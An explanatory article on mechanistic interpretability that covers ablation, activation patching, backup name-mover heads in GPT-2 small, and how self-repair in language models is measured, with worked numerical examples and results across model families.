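# Self-repair and redundancy in language models, and what they mean for counterfactual claims from mechanisms

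## Language models as causal systems that can be intervened on

Researchers often find a small set of parts inside a language model that seems to do a particular job, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. When they disable those parts and run the model again, it still does the job, sometimes almost as well as before. Their description fit the intact model but led them to predict wrongly what the model would do without those parts.

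This puzzle came up in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by taking its computation apart, roughly as an engineer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. They call the compensation self-repair. People want mechanistic explanations largely to predict untried cases, such as an unusual prompt, a missing component, or a different course of training. These predictions are counterfactual claims, and self-repair casts doubt on how far a partial account of a mechanism can support them.

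### From text to scores

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The model then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is higher by d is e^d times as probable. Researchers therefore often report the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured it in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on sentences that name two people and stop just before a name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right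 continuation is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives every token up to the current one a weight, blends information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently; GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Here, "component" means any part whose output a researcher can change separately, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

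What ties the components together is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel. At each token position the model keeps a running sum. It starts as the token's own vector, and every component adds its output to it. If z is the stream after a given layer, a the summed output of that layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP layer, then

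z(layer l) = z(layer l − 1) + a(layer l) + m(layer l).

After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. A component's output is a term in the final sum and also part of the input to every later component, any of which may change its own output as a result. This is why a component's direct effect on the logits can differ from its total effect. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative.

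### A causal model with nothing hidden

A structural causal model is a set of variables, some of which are set from outside, while each of the others is computed from other variables by a rule. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply this definition to a transformer. The input text is set from outside, the components' outputs and the logits are computed, and the connections in the computation form the causal graph. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a minimal example, a chain in which an input X determines a hidden value H1, H1 determines H2, and H2 determines the output Y. The network contains no randomness, so the same input always produces the same values. Randomness enters only if a program then samples the next token from the output probabilities.

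Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. Suppose that in Asiaee's chain H1 is twice X, H2 is H1 plus 1, and Y is three times H2. If X is 2, then H1 is 4, H2 is 5, and Y is 15. If we intervene to set H1 to 0, H2 becomes 1 and Y becomes 3, but X is still 2. Someone who only observed that H1 was 0 would infer that X was also 0. An experiment differs from an observation because setting a value breaks its link to whatever normally produces it. Similarly, when a researcher overwrites a head's output in a transformer, the later layers keep the same weights but compute from a different sum.

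Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we can read its weights and functions. They also note that researchers can measure and manipulate its internals with a precision nobody has for brains, weather or economies. But we still lack an account of the network at a level that people can follow.

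*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks questions about association lowest, then questions about intervention, then counterfactual questions about one particular case. The paper argues that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable on the usual evidence, because they require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This claim seems too strong for the bare network. Pearl's method is to infer the hidden background of the observed case, make the change, and recompute. In a deterministic network, the input and the weights are the whole background, so rerunning the same prompt with the change made gives the answer. The objection has much more force against a simplified account with variables such as "the name that occurs twice", where nobody has written down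 rules for everything the account leaves out.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a component during a run by replacing its contribution to the sum with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input, usually drawn at random. Activation patching also uses the component's output on another input, but the researcher chooses that input to differ from the original in one respect.

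An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that on the sentence about Mary and John, the intact model's logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 3.5, with 2.0 coming from one head and 1.5 from everything else. On three reference sentences, the head adds 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0 to this difference, an average of 0.5. If the last clause is changed to "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer, the head adds −2.0. Assume that later components do not respond to changes in the head's output.

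| Intervention on the head | What the head now adds | Logit difference | Fall from 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Resample ablation (third reference sentence) | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Activation patching (from "Mary gave") | −2.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

The same head's apparent importance ranges from 1.5 to 4.0 depending on the intervention, and only the patch changes the answer to "John". The result of resampling also depends on which reference sentence is drawn (the first would have left the logit difference at 3.0), so McGrath and colleagues average over patches from 15 other prompts. The table is based on the assumption that later components do not respond to the intervention, which self-repair violates.

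Zero ablation has few advantages beyond simplicity. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so a head's output still carried the information that a name belongs there, but not which name.

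The value that replaces a component's output can also cause damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, where the substitute value disrupts later components by making one input look like another or by contradicting what the rest of the network has computed. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, this damage was 11.1 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resample ablation and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation, so spoofing accounted for at least two thirds of the damage measured by each standard method.

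The choice of replacement values matters even more when researchers replace most of the network at once. One test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept the outputs of only the components that a search had selected for a prediction, and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when the other outputs were set to zero and in 3 percent when they were replaced with resampled values. The higher rate is misleading, because setting outputs to zero also removed the effect of components that had been working against the prediction.

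Grant and Han (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push internal states outside the range that the model normally produces. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs. This complicates the study of self-repair, because what looks like compensation for a missing component could in principle be a reaction to the unusual value that replaced its output.

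Activation patching does the most to keep the substitute value natural. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure using two prompts and three runs. The researcher first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the internal values. The second run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives the baseline answer, "Rome". In the third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the value at one layer and position with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that value was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. Repeating the test across layers and positions maps where the model carries that difference. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch from "The Louvre is in"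 tests for the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence tests for the language. The experiment cannot detect parts of the model that treat both prompts alike, and its result holds only for the kind of prompts used.

The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying values from a run with the right answer into a run on an altered prompt, and "noising" for the reverse. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components is enough by itself, noising one of them changes nothing because the other still produces the behaviour, but denoising each one identifies both.

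### What someone who asserts a circuit claims

Nanda says in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that "circuit" is a fuzzy term. Wang and colleagues give it a workable definition by treating the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour, such as the 26 attention heads they found for the name task. It has its own outputs, which are the logits the model produces when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

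Identifying a circuit therefore means claiming that these components produce the behaviour and that replacing the rest with average values would change it little (faithfulness measures this). Researchers usually make the further, bolder claim that the circuit carries out a particular algorithm. For the name task, the algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Geiger and colleagues treat the algorithm as a small causal model, which explains the network if changing one of its steps has the same result as making the corresponding change to the network's internals. Nobody expects a perfect match with large models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the fit as a matter of degree, measured by the share of paired interventions that have the same result.

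According to Joshi and colleagues, ablation experiments alone show only that disabling a circuit changes the behaviour, on the prompts tested and with the replacement chosen. They do not rule out that another set of components could produce the same behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. Language models did most of the classifying, so the figure is rough.

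### Three kinds of counterfactual claim

The question "What would the model have done if things had been different?" can mean at least three things, which Joshi and colleagues distinguish by what changes.

A claim about other inputs concerns a different prompt, such as the claim that the model would have answered "Alice" if the sentence had named Alice instead of Mary. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running that prompt. A claim about internal states concerns the same prompt with something changed inside the run, such as the claim that the model would still have answered "Mary" if this head had output its average value. Ablation and patching test such claims, and self-repair bears on them most directly. A claim about weights or training concerns a different model, for instance one whose training text contained no sentences with two names. Testing it requires editing the weights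 or retraining, and retraining a large model is rarely affordable.

Some weight edits are equivalent to ablations. For example, setting a head's output weights to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the head on every input. Training a model from the start without that head is a different intervention, because all the other weights would settle at different values, and ablating the head in the trained model doesn't directly show what those values would be.

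A record of past behaviour is a weak basis for any of these claims. Suppose that in every recorded sentence, the person who receives the drink is named first. A model that outputs the name that occurs only once and a model that outputs the first name will agree on the entire record. But given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first model outputs "Mary" and the second outputs "John". Someone who knew which procedure a model used could predict its output without having seen such a sentence. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions or the answers to counterfactual questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several distinct explanations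 of a network can account equally well for the same inputs and outputs.

There is good reason to look inside a network, but an explanation that people can follow has to leave out most of its components. Suppose one network has a single attention head that writes the answer, and a second network has the same head plus a later one that writes the answer only when the residual stream does not already contain it. The two networks give identical outputs on every input, so their behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, and a circuit consisting of the first head correctly describes how both normally run. But ablating that head makes only the first network fail, because the later head in the second network then writes the answer.

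## Backup heads and redundancy

GPT-2 small resembles the network with the extra, compensating head. Wang and colleagues discovered this unexpectedly while checking whether their circuit for the name task was complete.

### How GPT-2 small finds the name

The sentence about Mary and John opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and stops after "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small predicts the next word at the last token, "to", so information about the names has to reach that position. Wang and colleagues traced its route backwards from the logits by path patching. This form of activation patching changes what one head passes to a chosen receiver and leaves out any influence that travels through other heads. They label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token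 a large weight. The model runs the steps in this order:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route. An earlier head has already copied "John" onto the word after it, "went", and the induction heads attend to the word that carries this mark.
2. At "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", here John) attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name.
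3. Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the names, mostly to "Mary" because of the inhibition, and raise the score of the name they attend to.
4. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but lower the score of the name they attend to.

The inhibition signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from altered sentences. Let p be 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. Let t be 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. They found that

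logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t,

with an average error of 7 percent of the normal value. With both parts reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers, then, do not work out which name is right. They copy the name that earlier heads steer them to, and any other head that can copy names and picks up the same signal could do the same.

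A test on the weights supports this reading. Wang and colleagues gave each name mover the vector for a name, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among its top five output tokens. The name was among them in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

### Ablating the name movers

The circuit has several heads of most types, so Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name movers at once to check for others they might have missed. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model to see which heads now affected the logits directly. Heads that had pushed weakly towards the right name now provided most of the push towards it. Part of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which pushed less hard against the right name. One of them, head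 10.7, now pushed towards it.

To pick out the backup heads, they set aside heads that already had another role and kept those whose effect was above 2 percent, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Eight heads remained. In the intact model these eight do quite different things:

| Head | Attends to | Effect on the scores before the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mostly "Mary" | Raises "Mary", much as the name movers do |
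| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" about equally | Raises both names |
| 11.2 | Mostly the first "John" | Raises "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Raises "John" according to the main text, lowers it according to the appendix |

Head 11.2 changed its behaviour, favouring the wrong name before the ablation and the right one afterwards. The first four heads were already doing a weaker version of what the name movers do.

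### Redundancy, backup and degeneracy

A model has redundancy when more than one route through it can produce the same output on its own. The routes may all be active at once, or one may stay inactive until another fails. For example, suppose heads A and B in two hypothetical networks can each add 2 to the right answer's score. In the first network, both heads always add 2, and a later component caps the total at 2. In the second, B adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing, so B is a pure backup head.

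| Network | B writes, A intact | B writes, A ablated | Score, intact | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B as backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The networks score the same under every ablation, and only measuring B's own output distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model combines the results of two identical circuits with an OR. Someone who finds only one of them has a circuit that does the task perfectly well but misses half the mechanism.

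Without the cap, the first network's score would be 4, and ablating A would halve it, although the right answer would probably still have the highest score. Whether two routes count as redundant can therefore depend on whether "the same output" means the same answer or the same score.

Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that different structures perform the same function. It depends on how the structures work, not on when they are active. Two heads with the same weights would be redundant but not degenerate. For example, the first step of GPT-2 small's circuit is degenerate because duplicate token heads find the earlier "John" directly, while induction heads find it through information stored at the following word.

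Removing a component without much harm does not by itself show redundancy. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes an experiment that ablated the 48 heads in a six-layer translation model one at a time, and only 17 of these ablations substantially reduced quality. Some of the other 31 heads may have had substitutes, while others may have contributed nothing. Ablating components together gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the name task well when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but failed when all of those later layers were removed together. This fits redundancy, though many small losses could also add up to a failure.

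The meaning of "backup" also varies. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses "backup response" for the net change in the contributions of nearly all the remaining heads and MLP layers, including heads that were already doing the job. After ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, this response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits that the network recovered. Such a total does not show that any particular head is a backup.

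### Reserve parts or a shared skill

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot fit the word "backup", which suggests a part held in reserve. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so ablating the name movers does not change the inputs or outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Their measured effect on the logits can change only through what later parts of the network do with those outputs. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) left both heads out of their tests because an intervention on 9.6 and 9.9 cannot reach them.

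The backup heads as a group were also active before the ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured their joint direct contribution at 0.57 before the ablation and 1.68 after it, although they call the backups dormant.

The name task may have made the backup heads look more specialised than they are. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports instances of backup heads moving names in more general text with nothing ablated, but doesn't report how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that something written to the residual stream between them normally keeps the backup heads from acting on it.

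Many more heads appear to have the skill. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduce a method called MAPS that looks for it in the weights, without running the model on any text. They multiply three matrices: E, which turns tokens into vectors; W, which turns what a head attends to into what it writes; and U, which turns vectors into logits. The product

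M = E W U

has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t estimates how strongly the head promotes token t when it attends to token s. A head that copies names should have high scores where a name's row meets its own column. Elhelo and Geva count a head as a name copier if, for at least 15 percent of the names on a list, the name itself has the highest score in its row. That is a low bar, but random weights rarely clear the thresholds they use. Across all the relations they tested in GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads.

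In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified all three name movers and 21 other name-copying heads, which together make up a sixth of the model's 144 heads. Six of the 21 were known backups, and the method missed the other two known backups. The remaining 15 were not part of the published circuit, but their outputs when they attended to a name agreed closely with the scores from their weights (a correlation of 0.94). A head's behavior depends on the prompt. Head 8.11 copies 88 percent of names according to its weights, but it copied 23 percent after "This is a document about" and 92 percent in a prompt that paired each name with itself. The number of name-copying heads varies a lot between models, from 71 in GPT-2 XL to 3 in Llama-3.1 8B, so the large number in GPT-2 small may not be typical.

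The copying skill may not be specific to names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the name task in GPT-2 medium with a task that asks for the colour of one of three objects. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, and mostly the same heads copied names in one task and colours in the other. But head 18.5 mattered much more for names, while head 15.14 mattered most for colours. Someone who studied only one task could easily mistake a head that matters mainly in another task for a backup.

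Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the backup heads switch on when the name movers fail. Instead of deleting the signal from 9.6 and 9.9, they varied it in steps. They used a scale λ on which 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the same sentence with the names exchanged, and 0 is halfway between. A head that waits for a failure should stay level at first and then rise. For most of the later heads, the response was close to a straight line,

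contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the name movers' signal. A negative γ means that the head contributes more as that signal weakens. Seven of the ten later heads followed this rule, all with negative γ, and four of them were on the original list of backups. Moving from the normal signal to the halfway point raised the contributions of those four by about 0.25 in total. It raised the contribution of the negative name mover 10.7 by 0.89.

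Heads 10.1 and 10.6, which already behaved like name movers, showed no clear response. That result depends on the choice of reference sentences, because all ten heads responded under a different choice. The evidence for a straight-line response is stronger, since lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two settings in between. A straight-line response is evidence against a switch-like mechanism, but a head whose contribution grows gradually could still serve as a backup. "Backup" is therefore a fair name for what some of these heads do on one task after one ablation, but backing up other heads is probably not the function of most of them.

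### Why training might produce compensation

Compensation does not require dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, since a model that learns to predict without relying on any one value might well develop substitutes for missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout or related techniques that skip whole layers during training. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in models that use it.

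This makes the origin of the compensation harder to explain. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that redundancy keeps a model working when components fail. But no component fails during training without dropout, so training cannot directly reward compensation. Whatever produces the compensation must improve the intact model's predictions or be a by-product of something that does.

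One possibility is that heads with different jobs overlap on some text. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but point out that parts can look redundant on a narrow slice of the training text. For example, two heads might both copy names in sentences about Mary and John but do different jobs elsewhere. The uneven behaviour of head 8.11 fits this explanation but falls well short of proving it.

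Self-repair may also be a side effect of hedging, which Wang and colleagues speculate the negative name movers help the model do. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose only two names are possible. A model that gives its preferred name 99 percent has a loss of 0.01 when that name is right and 4.61 when it is wrong. At 90 percent, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which is better on average if the preferred name is wrong more than about 4 percent of the time. Heads that suppress confident predictions could therefore be useful in the intact model, and ablating the heads behind a prediction would also weaken that suppression. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in under 1 percent of the test sentences, so hedging would have to reduce the loss on other text.

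Rushing and Nanda conjecture more broadly that many layers each improve a running guess, so a later layer can do work that earlier layers left undone. They also warn that some apparent repair may be a by-product of ablation. Ablation cannot explain all of it, because *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports compensation in Pythia-410M after crude rounding of some heads' weights, which damaged those heads but left them running.

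On a true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in four instruction-tuned models and in their base models, so instruction tuning did not create them. Why they arise is still conjecture. None of these studies trained the same model with and without dropout, or followed the backup heads through training to see whether they learned to copy names before or after the name movers did.

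## Self-repair as a gap between direct and total effect

To measure how much a network compensates for losing a component, researchers compare what the component adds to the output by itself with what the output loses when they ablate it. If nothing compensated, ablating a head that adds 2 to the right answer's score would lower that score by at least 2. The usual measure of self-repair is the head's own contribution minus the actual drop in the score.

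### Three kinds of effect

McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from causal inference. For a given prompt, let Y be the score of interest, Z the output of one component and M the outputs of all the others. In the intact run, Z has the value z and M has the value m. Ablation changes Z to z′, and M becomes m′ if the other components are free to respond. Then

total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

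direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m).

Ablating a component in the ordinary way measures its total effect on the score. Its direct effect is how much the score would drop if the component were ablated but every other component kept its original output. Its indirect effect is how much the score would change if the component kept its original output but all the others took the values they would have had after its ablation.

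In an invented example, a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. When that head is missing, a later head adds a little more and a later MLP layer subtracts a little less.

| What each part adds | Intact | Head ablated, others fixed | Head ablated, others respond | Head kept, others as after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A later head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
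| A later MLP layer | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logit | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Change | | −0.5 (direct) | −0.2 (total) | +0.3 (indirect) |

The total effect here is the sum of the other two, because the logit is a sum of contributions. In a real transformer, this holds exactly only if the final rescaling stays fixed. Researchers also use "direct effect" for the contribution itself. In that usage, this head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it changes the direct effect by −0.5.

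McGrath and colleagues compute the direct effect from the intact run alone, multiplying the component's output by the model's final matrix and using the rescaling factor from that run. Only outputs at the last token position can directly affect the next word, because anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first. The duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, whose outputs are at the second "John", therefore have no direct effect on the prediction at "to".

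### Why the loss should be larger, and how to measure the shortfall

Ablation removes both what a component adds to the score and what it supplies to later components. McGrath and colleagues therefore expected ablation to lower the score by at least as much as the component's direct effect, and possibly by much more if later components broke down without their usual input. In the model they studied, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

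Rushing and Nanda turn the discrepancy into a formula:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, but ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table uses the same numbers, and there self-repair equals the indirect effect. In a real model, self-repair also includes any change in the final rescaling. Rushing and Nanda usually replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit. They can therefore treat the change in direct effect as the loss of the original direct effect.

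A negative value can mean either compensation or a further loss. If a head lowers the correct token's logit by 0.5 and ablating it raises that logit by only 0.2, the formula gives −0.3, because later components have compensated for part of the ablation. The formula also gives −0.3 if a head raises the logit by 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8, but in this case later components contribute less to the logit without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this second case downstream breakage and leave it out of their study.

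Repair and breakage can occur in the same ablation, and the formula gives only their net effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* partly separates them in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers ablated heads that together contributed 0.89 to the logit difference on the name task, and the logit difference fell by only 0.48. When they repeated the ablation with the main compensating heads held at their original outputs, it fell by 1.77. About 0.88 of that loss was beyond the ablated heads' own contribution and came from the response of the rest of the network. McGrath and colleagues were therefore right to expect that an ablation could do further damage downstream, although compensation more than made up for that damage in this model.

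### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact the model can supply, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, and recalculated the direct effects of all the later layers. They measured effects on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, minus the average logit over the vocabulary, because only differences between logits matter. The compensation for an ablation is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects.

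In McGrath and colleagues' first examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the later attention layer's increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit the name is loose, because sometimes only one head grows and the output still suffers on average.

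To see how general this was, they compared direct effect and compensation across all the prompts, layer by layer. Early attention layers showed no clear relation, because ablating them does a lot of damage even though they have almost no direct effect. The last layers showed none either, because few layers come after them to compensate. The relation was strong in the layers between and peaked at layer 23 of 32, where direct effect and compensation shared 92 percent of their variance.

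The 92 percent figure describes how predictable the compensation was from one prompt to the next, not how much of the loss the network restored. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the network restored about 70 percent of the loss, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of about 0.6. The fitted lines had slopes below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so restoration was incomplete in those layers.

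### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

Removing every head in a layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts of this kind are rather alike. Rushing and Nanda expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results. They ablated the attention heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they also averaged each head's results over the 2 percent of tokens where that effect was largest.

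Self-repair appeared in all these models, mostly in the later layers, and was usually partial. It appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No heads or MLP layers come after them, so only the final rescaling could have caused this repair.

The averages hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were clearly repaired on average, but on individual tokens the compensation could be far smaller or far larger than the direct effect. Where it was larger, the model predicted the next token better without the head. For another head, 20.14, the amount that ablation hurt the prediction had no clear relation to the head's direct effect, even though that effect was sometimes substantial. A rule such as "late heads are 70 percent repaired" does not fit these data. The strong relation at layer 23 of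 the Chinchilla model may therefore be partly due to the similarity of its prompts, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Stating self-repair as a percentage of direct effect creates a further problem, because a head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on one token, and 0.3 of it is restored after ablation. On another token its direct effect is 0.01, but ablating it raises the logit by 0.05, so the repair is 0.06. Self-repair is 30 percent on the first token and 600 percent on the second, for an average of 315 percent. Dividing total repair by total direct effect instead gives 0.36 out of 1.01, or 36 percent. To avoid extreme percentages, Rushing and Nanda use only the tokens with the largest direct effects and, for some results, limit each percentage to between 0 and 100. The limits make the averages readable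 but hide overshooting and breakage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* divides average repair by average direct effect, which avoids the extreme values while still counting overshooting and breakage.

### Larger and newer models

That choice lets us compare models of different sizes. The researchers ablated enough heads in each of six Pythia models to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 from the logit difference, and measured the result on 2,000 new name-task prompts. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

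| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better at the task after the ablation than before, while the three larger ones lost more than half of the removed contribution. Almost all of the change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so it looks more like a step than a steady trend. A separate comparison at 0.5 logits gave a similar contrast, with about 0.55 restored in the smallest model and 0.12 in the largest.

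Comparisons between models need to match the size of the damage, because ablating the ten highest-ranked heads removes anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. The pattern also appears outside Pythia and with damage other than ablation. When the researchers crudely rounded some heads' weights in OPT, another open model family, 41 percent of the loss in those heads' contribution reached the output at 125 million parameters and 98 percent at 6.7 billion.

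The safest reading is that larger models restored less on the name task, within one family trained on the same text in the same order. This does not mean that large models in general repair little. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70 percent, more than twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size. The two experiments used different tasks, components, replacement values and scores, and any of these could account for the gap.

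In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related response in more recent models by comparing the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, even with nothing ablated. When they varied the earlier layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size, the opposition grew roughly in proportion to it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the missing direction, mostly in the earlier part of the network.

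This measure compares vectors and does not track any token's logit, so it is not the same quantity as self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues also found no such pattern in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair. Correction between neighbouring layers therefore can't be the general explanation for self-repair, although it might contribute in the model families that show it.

In a third result, on retrieval from long documents, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares heads that raise the answer's score by drawing on the relevant passage with heads whose contribution is just as large but comes from elsewhere in the text. Ablating the first group sharply worsened the answers, while ablating the second did no more harm than ablating random heads. Direct effect therefore predicted the harm from ablation poorly, but self-repair may not be the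 reason. The experiment used mean ablation, which preserves the part of a head's contribution that is constant across inputs, and it scored the written answer, which can stay the same while its logit falls.

### What each measure leaves out

A head can be essential even if it has almost no direct effect. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer the name mover heads towards the right name, so most of their influence is indirect. Direct effect also counts a component's output in full, even when a later component cancels it.

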